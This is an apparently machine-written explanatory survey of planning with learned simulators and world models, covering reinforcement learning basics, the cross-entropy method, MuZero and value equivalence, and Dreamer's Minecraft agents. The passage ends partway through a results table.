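# Learned simulators and world models as evaluators for planning open-world actions

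## Searching over actions in a model before taking them

A system that plans by simulation predicts the outcome of each of several actions, scores the predictions, and carries out the action with the best score. The predictions come from a simulator, which can be anything that predicts an action's outcome without carrying out the action. Engineers write some simulators, such as physics engines, by hand. Other simulators are world models, which learn from recorded experience what follows from an action in a given situation. Most world models today are neural networks.

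The idea of testing actions in a model before taking them is much older than the neural networks now used to do it. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such models, traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. For example, a driver uses such a model when they picture their lorry failing to fit under a bridge and take another road.

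### States, rewards and rollouts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take. At each moment the world is in some *state*, a description of everything that matters for what happens next. An agent (a person, a robot, a program) takes an *action*. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the step was, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor (explained below) make up a Markov decision process.

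Often the agent cannot see the state and gets only observations, such as a camera frame or an error log. Such a process is called "partially observable", and a world model for it usually works with a latent state, an internal numerical summary of the situation. The model infers each latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation (Li, He and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI*).

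The agent wants a high *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get rewards sooner. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. This number is called the *effective horizon*. Rewards far beyond this horizon add little to the total, and planners often use it as the number of steps to look ahead.

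Looking further ahead takes more computing time, and it can also lead to worse plans when the model comes from limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor used to judge a policy from the one the planner uses. When the planner's factor is 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As the factor rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transitions, so a planner whose model is built from a handful of observations has more ways to choose the wrong one. The team generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and judged every policy with a factor of 0.99. Planners could do better with a lower factor than that, and the best factor tended to rise with the amount of data.

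A planner computes a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states obtained by applying actions one after another in the model. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors can accumulate.

### The proposer, the evaluator and the search

Planning with a model involves three distinct jobs. The *proposer* generates candidate actions or plans. The *evaluator* scores them, here by simulating their outcomes. The *search* selects which candidates to simulate, compares their scores and returns the best one.

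The proposer can be as simple as a random number generator. In random shooting, the planner draws action sequences at random, rolls each one out in the model and picks the best. A better proposer reduces the search needed. TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated bodies and robots, fills part of its pool of candidates with action sequences from a trained policy and the rest with random variations on its last plan.

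The search procedure matters even when the simulator is accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) the option of trying an action in a simulator before taking it. In the game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the models did worse on average with the simulator than without it; the GPT-5 family was the exception. Some models called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and misuse of the predicted rollouts was common, at about 15%. These models are now more than a year old, and newer models will have different percentages. But although the evaluator was near-perfect, the models had no fixed procedure for using it, so each had to decide when to simulate and how to interpret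 the result. A search procedure removes both decisions by simulating every candidate in the pool and ranking them by score.

### Planning at the moment of decision, or training beforehand

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a world model while choosing its next action, from background planning, in which the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not acting. MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari, searches at decision time. Dreamer trains a policy on experience generated by its world model, then follows that policy without searching.

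Background planning of this kind goes back to Dyna, a family of programs that Richard Sutton introduced at the start of the 1990s. After each real step, a Dyna program updates its world model, then takes a number of imagined steps inside the model. It learns from real and imagined steps in the same way. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested this on a maze of six by nine cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With no imagined steps, the program was a plain trial-and-error learner, and halfway through its second trip it had learned only the last move before the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had learned good moves for a large part of the maze by the same point, and it generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

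Sutton then changed the maze while the programs were running. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, two of three Dyna variants found the detour after about 800 steps, while the third almost stopped collecting rewards. Next he left the old path open and added a shortcut. Only one variant found it, the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time. If an action wrongly looks good in the model, the agent tries it and discovers the error, but the agent avoids actions that wrongly look bad, so those errors can last indefinitely.

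*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two kinds of planning in tasks that need fast responses. Background planning did better when both were in their classical forms, but modern decision-time methods matched or beat it. Decision-time planning also has a practical advantage when the goal changes, because the search can use a new score without anyone retraining a policy.

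### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common way to search over continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. Reuven Rubinstein invented it to estimate the probability of very rare events. He soon noticed that it could also solve optimization problems, because finding an excellent solution by random sampling is a rare event too.

de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, explain it with a guessing game. Someone has hidden a string of ten zeros and ones, and will reveal only how many positions of a guess are right. The method starts with a probability of one half for a 1 in each position and draws 50 guesses. It keeps the best tenth, and resets each position's probability to the share of the kept guesses that have a 1 there. Then it draws 50 more. In their run the score needed to make the cut was 7 out of 10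 in the first round, 9 in the second and 10 in the third, by which time every probability had settled on the right answer. That took 150 guesses, out of 1,024 possible strings.

Planning in a world model works the same way, with action sequences in place of strings and a bell curve in place of coin flips. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model trained directly on images, gives typical settings:

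1. Start with a bell curve for each number in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 300 plans.
3. Roll out each plan in the world model and compute its cost, for instance the distance between the final predicted state and the goal.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest plans, known as the elites.
5. Set the mean and spread of the curves to those of the elites, and go back to step 2.

After 30 rounds the planner returns the mean of the final distribution. That makes 9,000 rollouts for one plan.

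CEM needs only a score from the model, so it works with any simulator, learned or hand-built. But it is wasteful. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) argues that blind sampling ignores gradients, which a neural network can supply and which point towards better plans. Even so, according to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), a paper on faster planning, researchers often still prefer CEM to gradient methods because it performs better at navigation and at manipulation tasks with a lot of contact. Another risk is that if all the elites happen to share a mistake, the distribution narrows around it and later rounds hardly sample anything else.

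### Replanning

A planner rarely carries out the whole plan. It takes the first action, observes what happened, and searches again from there. This is called model predictive control. It keeps errors from accumulating because each new search starts from a real observation rather than a prediction made several steps earlier.

*Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which replanning still leads to the wrong first move. If the agent goes down, it gets 20. If it goes up, it reaches one of two places with equal probability. In one, it gets 30 for going up again and nothing for going down, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Any plan that starts with up and fixes both moves in advance earns 15 on average, so a search over fixed sequences prefers down. But an agent that went up could see where it was before its second move and get 30 every time. Replanning doesn't help, because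 the agent has already gone down by the time it searches again. Searching over fixed sequences undervalues actions whose benefit lies in what the agent will learn from them.

### Open-world actions

Sutton's maze is a closed world. The program always knows which cell it is in, every move has one of a few known results, and reaching the goal returns it to the start. An *open-world action* is taken in a setting that is only partly observed and cannot be reset, and where nobody has listed the possible outcomes in advance. Qian and colleagues give a household example in which a robot opens a window to let smoke out, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill. A designer listing outcomes could have included the room staying smoky, but probably not the papers blowing into the spill.

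Trial and error is risky in such settings because mistakes can't be undone. This is the main attraction of simulators, which allow tests that would be, as World Labs puts it, "dangerous, expensive, or impossible to run in reality". For example, simulating a file's deletion takes a little computing time but doesn't risk losing the file.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a shared server. It can delete some old files, which is worth +10 if nobody misses them (probability 0.9) and −100 if another user still needs them (probability 0.1). Or it can compress the files, which is worth +8 if it works (probability 0.6) and otherwise changes nothing.

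- Deleting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1
- Compressing: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8

The agent should compress. Suppose its world model is correct except for the risk of deletion, which it estimates as 0.01. Deleting then scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so the agent deletes. It would have done better to choose between the two by tossing a coin, which is worth 1.9 on average under the true risk.

The error is easy to make because any risk estimate below about 4.7% reverses the choice. If the model learned from a log of 20 past deletions, there is a 12% chance that the log contains no losses. The model would still score well on the usual measures, since "nothing bad happens" is the right forecast nine times out of ten. If the model had instead overestimated the risk at 20%, the agent would still have compressed, so the error would have done no harm. Choosing a plan because the model overestimates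 its value is called model exploitation, and here it happens with only two candidate plans.

Even with an accurate model, the agent can choose badly here if the horizon is short. Suppose the model correctly estimates the risk at 0.1, but the loss appears only thirty steps later, when a monthly job looks for the file. With γ = 0.9, the −100 shrinks to about −4.2, deleting scores 8.6, and the agent deletes again. Short horizons helped in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, but they also heavily discount delayed losses like this one.

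### The argument in four premises

There is a simple case for thinking that planning ability is cheap. It says that a system which only proposes actions becomes a capable planner once someone adds a simulator and a search. It needs four premises:

1. Candidates can come from a system that does not itself plan.
2. A model can score them without real trials.
3. Taking the best-scored candidate improves real outcomes, and more search improves them further.
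4. This carries over from games to open-world actions.

Each of these premises has some plausibility. Random shooting already proves the first for small problems. It is harder to satisfy for large ones. *LeWorldModel* notes that CEM struggles as the action space grows, and the search can't choose a good plan that was never proposed, so the result depends heavily on the proposer. The second is true of any simulator in a weak sense, since all of them return some score. But the argument needs scores that put the candidates in roughly the right order, especially near the top, and the server's model did not do that with two candidates. The third premise has the same problem, and its second half is a separate claim, because a longer search finds plans that score better in the model whether or not they are better in the world.

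The fourth matters most. In a maze or a board game, a program can fail a thousand times and use each failure to correct its model, but the agent on the server can correct its model this way only by deleting a file that somebody needed.

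## Value-equivalent models: MuZero

The strongest evidence for planning in a learned model comes from games. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a world model of each game it played and searched that model to choose its moves. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set a record on Atari video games.

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, also searched, but its engineers had given it an exact simulator of the rules. The search used the simulator to compute the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced the simulator in the search with a neural network. MuZero still gets a list of legal moves for the real position, but inside the search it can consider illegal moves or play on after checkmate.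 This does little harm, because the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

### Three learned functions

The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a latent state. For Go, the observations are the last eight board positions, and for Atari, the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics function* g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function* f takes a latent state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected return from that state).

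- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The policy is the proposer, and the rewards and values together are the evaluator. Applying g repeatedly gives a rollout, but it can't be viewed as a sequence of boards or screens because each latent state is a block of numbers that training does not require to resemble the real position.

### Tree search

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root is the present latent state and each branch is an action. Each *simulation* has three steps:

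1. **Selection.** Start at the root and keep choosing the action with the highest score, by the formula below, until the path reaches an action that the search has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** Apply g to that action to get a new node, and f to get the new node's policy and value.
3. **Backup.** Add up the predicted rewards along the path and the value of the new node, with the usual discounting. Average the result into the mean value Q of every action on the path.

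MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The selection score of an action a is

Q(a) + P(a) · c · √N / (1 + n(a)), where c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

P(a) is the action's *prior*, the probability the policy assigns to it, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action from this node. N is the total number of tries for all actions. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. The logarithm hardly matters until a node has thousands of visits, so until then c is about 1.25.

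Suppose a node has three moves and 36 visits so far, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.35 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

A has the higher mean value, but the search tries B because B has had few visits relative to its prior. If this simulation returns 0.25, B's mean value falls to 0.52 and its score to 0.76, so the next simulation goes to A.

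The prior strongly affects which moves the search tries. If all three moves had a prior of one third, C would score 1.75 and the search would try it immediately.

When the simulations run out, MuZero samples its real move with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root. It then observes the result and replans by searching again.

### Training on the search's own results

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position with h, and applies g to the actions that the player really took. At each of K = 5 steps it compares three predictions with what happened in the game:

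loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real reward u. The second compares the predicted value with a target z, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them. The third compares the predicted policy with π, the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that position. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

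If the search in the example had stopped after those 36 visits at the root, the targets for the three moves would be 72%, 25% and 3%. Training would then shift the policy from 60%, 35% and 5% towards these targets. The next search would start from better proposals, so its visit counts would be better targets.

### Results in games

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and did slightly better in Go with a smaller network at each node. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The previous record holder, R2D2, used no model and had a median of 1,921%. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

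Longer searches helped far more in Go than in Atari. MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. In Go it played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with an exact simulator, even at ten seconds per move, so a learned model can support searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this happened because the Atari models were less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without search.

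### Right about value and wrong about everything else

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model has to get right if its only use is to compute values. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman update* replaces each state's number with the expected next reward plus the discounted number of the state that follows:

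(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Repeating this update gives the value of the policy. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies.

A year later, the group proposed a looser version in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value in every state. Many wrong models meet this requirement, even when the set contains every policy.

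For example, suppose a robot in a corridor can turn left or right, collects a reward in the room it enters, and then stops. The reward is 10 in the kitchen, 5 in the lounge, 4 in the office and 0 in the cupboard.

| | Left leads to | Right leads to | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real building | kitchen (50%) or cupboard (50%) | office | 5 | 4 |
| Model | lounge | kitchen (40%) or cupboard (60%) | 5 | 4 |

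The model never predicts a room that the robot could really enter by turning that way. Yet both values are correct, so a planner that uses the model makes the right choice. Grimm and colleagues found the same thing in a grid of four rooms, where one of their models allowed diagonal moves that were impossible in the real grid but still gave every policy the right value.

Such a model can fail when the goal changes. If the kitchen's reward drops to 2, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is still worth 4. Given the new reward, the model computes 5 for left and 0.8 for right, so the robot turns left, which is the worse choice. A model with the correct transitions would have needed only the new reward to value both turns correctly. So a model that is only value equivalent can lose the advantage that decision-time planning has when the goal changes.

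*Proper Value Equivalence* also shows that if a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. This guarantee no longer holds if even one policy is left out, because that policy might be the best. MuZero is far from meeting this condition. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that its loss limits the value error only for the policy it is currently following. Adding a loss for the values of past policies slightly improved the median Atari score.

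### How accurate the learned model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's models are value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, the setting MuZero was designed for. They measured the error for a sequence of actions by comparing the sum of the model's predicted rewards with the real total.

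The first test used the easiest case, the policy that had collected the training data. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

Next they evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and at every stage of training they checked.

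They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large. In Breakout the effect was weaker, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. These errors matter most for planning, because search is meant to improve on the current policy, and searching longer in the model will not find a better policy that the model undervalues.

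He et al. then planned with these models. In all three games, MuZero's full search did much better than its policy alone, but part of the improvement could have come from the value network. They therefore replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model and ran the search both with the usual prior and with equal priors for all actions.

With equal priors, the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less than an exact model, and the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual prior, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with an exact model did. It never beat the policy in Breakout.

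### What the search contributes

If the model is this limited, it is not obvious why MuZero plays so well. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, took MuZero apart on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each version on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the full program 100%:

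| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None beyond one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but no search at test time | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate test on the finished agents, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points over following the policy, and only Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) gained a lot from it. During training, searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

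Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents much larger searches. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's, which they suspect happened because the model's errors accumulated. But replacing the model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The largest gain was in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. However, the simulator also contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would turn dangerous again.

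The policy already contains most of what the search would find. Schrittwieser and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their Atari results with a single simulation. They also found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions. When they replaced the search targets with those of a standard model-free method, the final score was much lower.

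This complicates the first premise of the simple case for low-compute planning, that the candidates can come from a system that does not plan. MuZero's proposer starts out that way, but by the end of training it has learned from millions of searches. At test time, most of MuZero's competence comes from the proposer, and search adds much less.

### Does the prior keep the search where the model is accurate?

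In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. He et al. think that in MuZero it also steers the search away from the model's worst errors, because the policy imitates the agent's past behaviour and the model is most accurate for actions the agent has often taken.

The best evidence that the prior also steers the search toward sequences the model predicts more accurately comes from longer searches. If the prior only saved time, its advantage should shrink as the number of simulations grows. It did shrink with the exact model, but with the learned model the advantage was larger, except in Breakout, and did not shrink quickly. Direct measurements of the model's errors in Cart Pole also showed that searches with the prior visited sequences on which the model was more accurate, but these measurements covered only one simple game at one early point in training.

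One of Hamrick and colleagues' experiments suggests that the model is only part of the explanation. They replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed even with an exact simulator, which rules out model error as the cause. In Sokoban, for instance, using five simulations to try each action once and then picking the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy. The likely cause is the value network, which had rarely been trained on the results of unlikely actions and overestimated the value of some of them.

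He and colleagues' interpretation is therefore probably right but too narrow. The prior keeps the search in regions where both the model and the value network have had plenty of data. It is a crude safeguard because it measures how often the agent would choose an action, not how wrong the model is about it. In the three-move example, C gets one visit out of 36 whether the model misjudges it or it is the best move on the board.

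The safeguard is also weaker in new situations, because the prior comes from a network with limited training data. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Searching in an exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what an agent would have reached by training on the new mazes.

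### Later versions

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later work has extended MuZero to learn from less data, learn from fixed records, and handle random environments and complicated sets of actions. Randomness is a particular problem because the original dynamics function predicts a single next state.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that MuZero's loss does not work properly with the obvious remedy, a model that samples from several possible next states. The loss penalizes spread in the predicted values, so training favours models with little spread, even if their average value is wrong. The paper proposes a corrected loss and finds that the correction matters for good results with such models. It also finds that IterVAML, a rival method with a different value-based loss, performs as well as MuZero or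 better on continuous control tasks, given a suitable way of learning values.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents COMET, which replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of slots for separate objects and searches over these slots. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies the MuZero recipe in linear systems with random noise, which are simple enough for mathematical proofs.

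### Video compression, and what MuZero needs

The best-known use of MuZero outside games is in video compression. An encoder has to choose how strongly to compress each frame, on a scale from 0 to 255. Bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a busy ending, so the encoder has to coordinate these choices across the whole video.

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to make these choices for VP9, a format YouTube uses. On 3,062 test clips, it needed 4.72% fewer bits than the standard software for the same quality, and a variant with a slightly different reward needed 6.28% fewer. It exceeded the target size on about 20% of the clips, compared with 64% for the standard software. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a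 portion of YouTube's live traffic. DeepMind later extended the work to how the encoder groups frames, according to its *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023).

This is a success on a practical task, but it is weak evidence for planning at the moment of decision. MuZero used search only during training. In the tests on the 3,062 clips, it took the policy's most probable action without searching, because encoding has to be fast. Mandhane and colleagues also found that predicting rewards, values and policies was not enough to train a useful model. They had to add predictions of other measurements from the encoder, which they call crucial for learning how encoding works.

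The task also resembles a game in ways that most practical tasks do not, because the encoder can process the same video repeatedly and every attempt gives an exact file size and quality score. Combining these two measures into one reward was still not straightforward. The team compared each attempt with the agent's own past average on the same video and target size, and gave +1 for doing better and −1 for doing worse. This requires several attempts at every combination of video and target.

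Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this position "simulator omnipotence", in which researchers can generate millions of trials at almost no cost. MuZero's Atari record took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero Reanalyze needs fewer frames because it repeats its searches on old games with the latest network. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, which is still more than a month of play. Open-world settings rarely allow nearly that many trials.

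MuZero also needs a reward that arrives often enough to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to do a lot before scoring any points, it scored 0, while the human tester scored 4,753. In Pitfall it scored 0, against 6,464 for the human. A model that learns only from rewards, values and policies has almost nothing to learn from until the agent starts to score. A household robot would have the same difficulty, since nobody scores most of what it does.

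He et al. suggest that a model which also predicts observations may generalize better when data are scarce, because every step then provides something to learn from. Hamrick et al. added such predictions to MuZero. The model became slightly more accurate and the agent behaved much as before, but their agents had plenty of data, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen with less.

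## Models that predict what will be seen: Dreamer and planning towards a goal image

A world model that predicts observations can start learning before the agent earns any rewards. Dreamer uses such a model to train a policy. Goal-image planners work without a policy and, when it is time to act, use the model to search for the plan whose predicted end is closest to a picture of the goal.

### Dreamer's world model

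Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts, a running memory h and a summary z of the current observation. Each step in the real environment goes as follows:

1. The *sequence model* updates the memory from the previous latent state and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
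2. The *dynamics predictor* gives a probability distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) for the new summary, using the memory alone.
3. The *encoder* gives a distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) for the same summary, using the new observation xₜ as well.
4. Three more networks take hₜ and zₜ and predict the reward rₜ, whether the episode continues (cₜ), and the observation itself.

An imagined rollout has no new observations, so it skips the encoder and samples each summary from the dynamics predictor.

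The training loss has three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

- L_pred = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
- L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and sg means that training does not adjust the distribution it is applied to. L_dyn therefore moves the dynamics predictor towards the encoder. L_rep moves the encoder towards the dynamics predictor, with a tenth of the weight, which makes the summaries easier to predict.

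The two KL terms have a trivial solution, in which the encoder produces the same summary for every observation. The dynamics predictor would then always be right, but the latent state would contain no information. This failure is known as *collapse*. Dreamer avoids it mainly through L_pred, because a summary that never changes can't be used to reconstruct different images. The max(1, …) also helps by switching the KL terms off once the two distributions are close.

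Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance on 14 tasks depended mostly on reconstruction. They tested this by stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent states. Hamrick and colleagues saw little change when they added observation predictions to MuZero, but MuZero already worked without them, whereas Dreamer was built around them.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

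The policy, which Dreamer's developers call the *actor*, learns together with a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from each latent state. Training starts from the latent state of a recorded step. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this continues for 16 steps. Each imagined step then gets an estimated return, computed backwards from the end of the rollout:

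R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

Here v′ is the critic's value for the next state and R′ is the estimated return from there. At the last step, R is the critic's value. If λ is 0, the estimate uses one predicted reward and then the critic's value. If λ is 1, it uses every predicted reward up to the end of the rollout.

The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor's loss is

−Σ [ (R − v) / max(1, S) · log π(a | s) + η H(π) ]

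Training makes an action more probable if its return exceeds the critic's estimate v and less probable if it falls short. S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by it lets the same settings work for tasks with very different rewards. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. A small bonus for entropy, weighted by η = 0.0003, keeps the actor trying different actions.

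With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the effective horizon is 333 steps, about twenty times the length of a 16-step imagined rollout. If rewards arrived at a constant rate, the rollout would supply about 5% of the return and the critic's estimate the other 95%. So Dreamer needs a model that is accurate for 16 steps and a critic that can estimate the rewards after that.

In the real environment, Dreamer samples actions from its actor without lookahead. It adds all of this experience to its training data. If the actor has learned to exploit an error in the model, the predicted reward will not arrive on the next real attempt, as happened with Sutton's Dyna programs.

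DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, it beat MuZero with a fraction of the compute. Larger models, up to 400 million parameters, scored higher and needed less experience.

The hardest test was collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools in a huge, randomly generated landscape. Players must obtain 11 other items first, which takes experienced humans about 20 minutes in total, diamond included. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents without human examples, and all ten found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. The game was somewhat simplified so that a single action crafted an item and blocks broke faster than usual. Every agent found a diamond at some point, but the result doesn't show that they could do so reliably.

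### Minecraft from recordings alone

An agent that learns through 1,400 hours of trial and error is still of little use where mistakes are permanent. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), instead learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game until the final test. At 20 frames per second, the recordings contain about 183 million frames, less than a hundredth of what MuZero used for its Atari record. Dreamer 4 also played with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, without the simplified crafting.

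Training had three phases.

In the first, a network called a tokenizer learned to compress video frames, and the world model learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. During training, the world model was given compressed frames mixed with random noise and learned to recover the clean versions. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes.

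The second phase was imitation. The team added outputs that predict the player's next actions and rewards, given one of 20 named tasks such as "mine iron ore":

loss = −Σ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), for n = 0 to 8

The third phase was imagination training. The policy played inside the fixed world model, and the reward predictor from the second phase scored the results. Let D⁺ be the imagined states where the return was at least the critic's estimate, and D⁻ the others. The policy's loss was

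(1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ ln π(a | s) over D⁻ − α/|D⁺| · Σ ln π(a | s) over D⁺ + β · average KL[π ‖ π_prior]

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The first two terms use only the sign of R − v, so a task with large rewards does not drown out the others. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from the imitation policy of phase two. It has much the same effect as MuZero's prior, since it keeps the agent close to behaviour that the recordings cover. Dreamer 4 probably needs this more than MuZero does, because no real attempt ever corrects its model.

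Half of each training batch consisted of clips of a player completing one of the tasks. The team had a similar reason for not training the world model's predictions on these clips. A model trained mostly on successes would generate overly optimistic futures.

The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. The comparison includes VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of web video, and three policies that only imitate. One of these started from scratch, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's own world model. The numbers are the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item:

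| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
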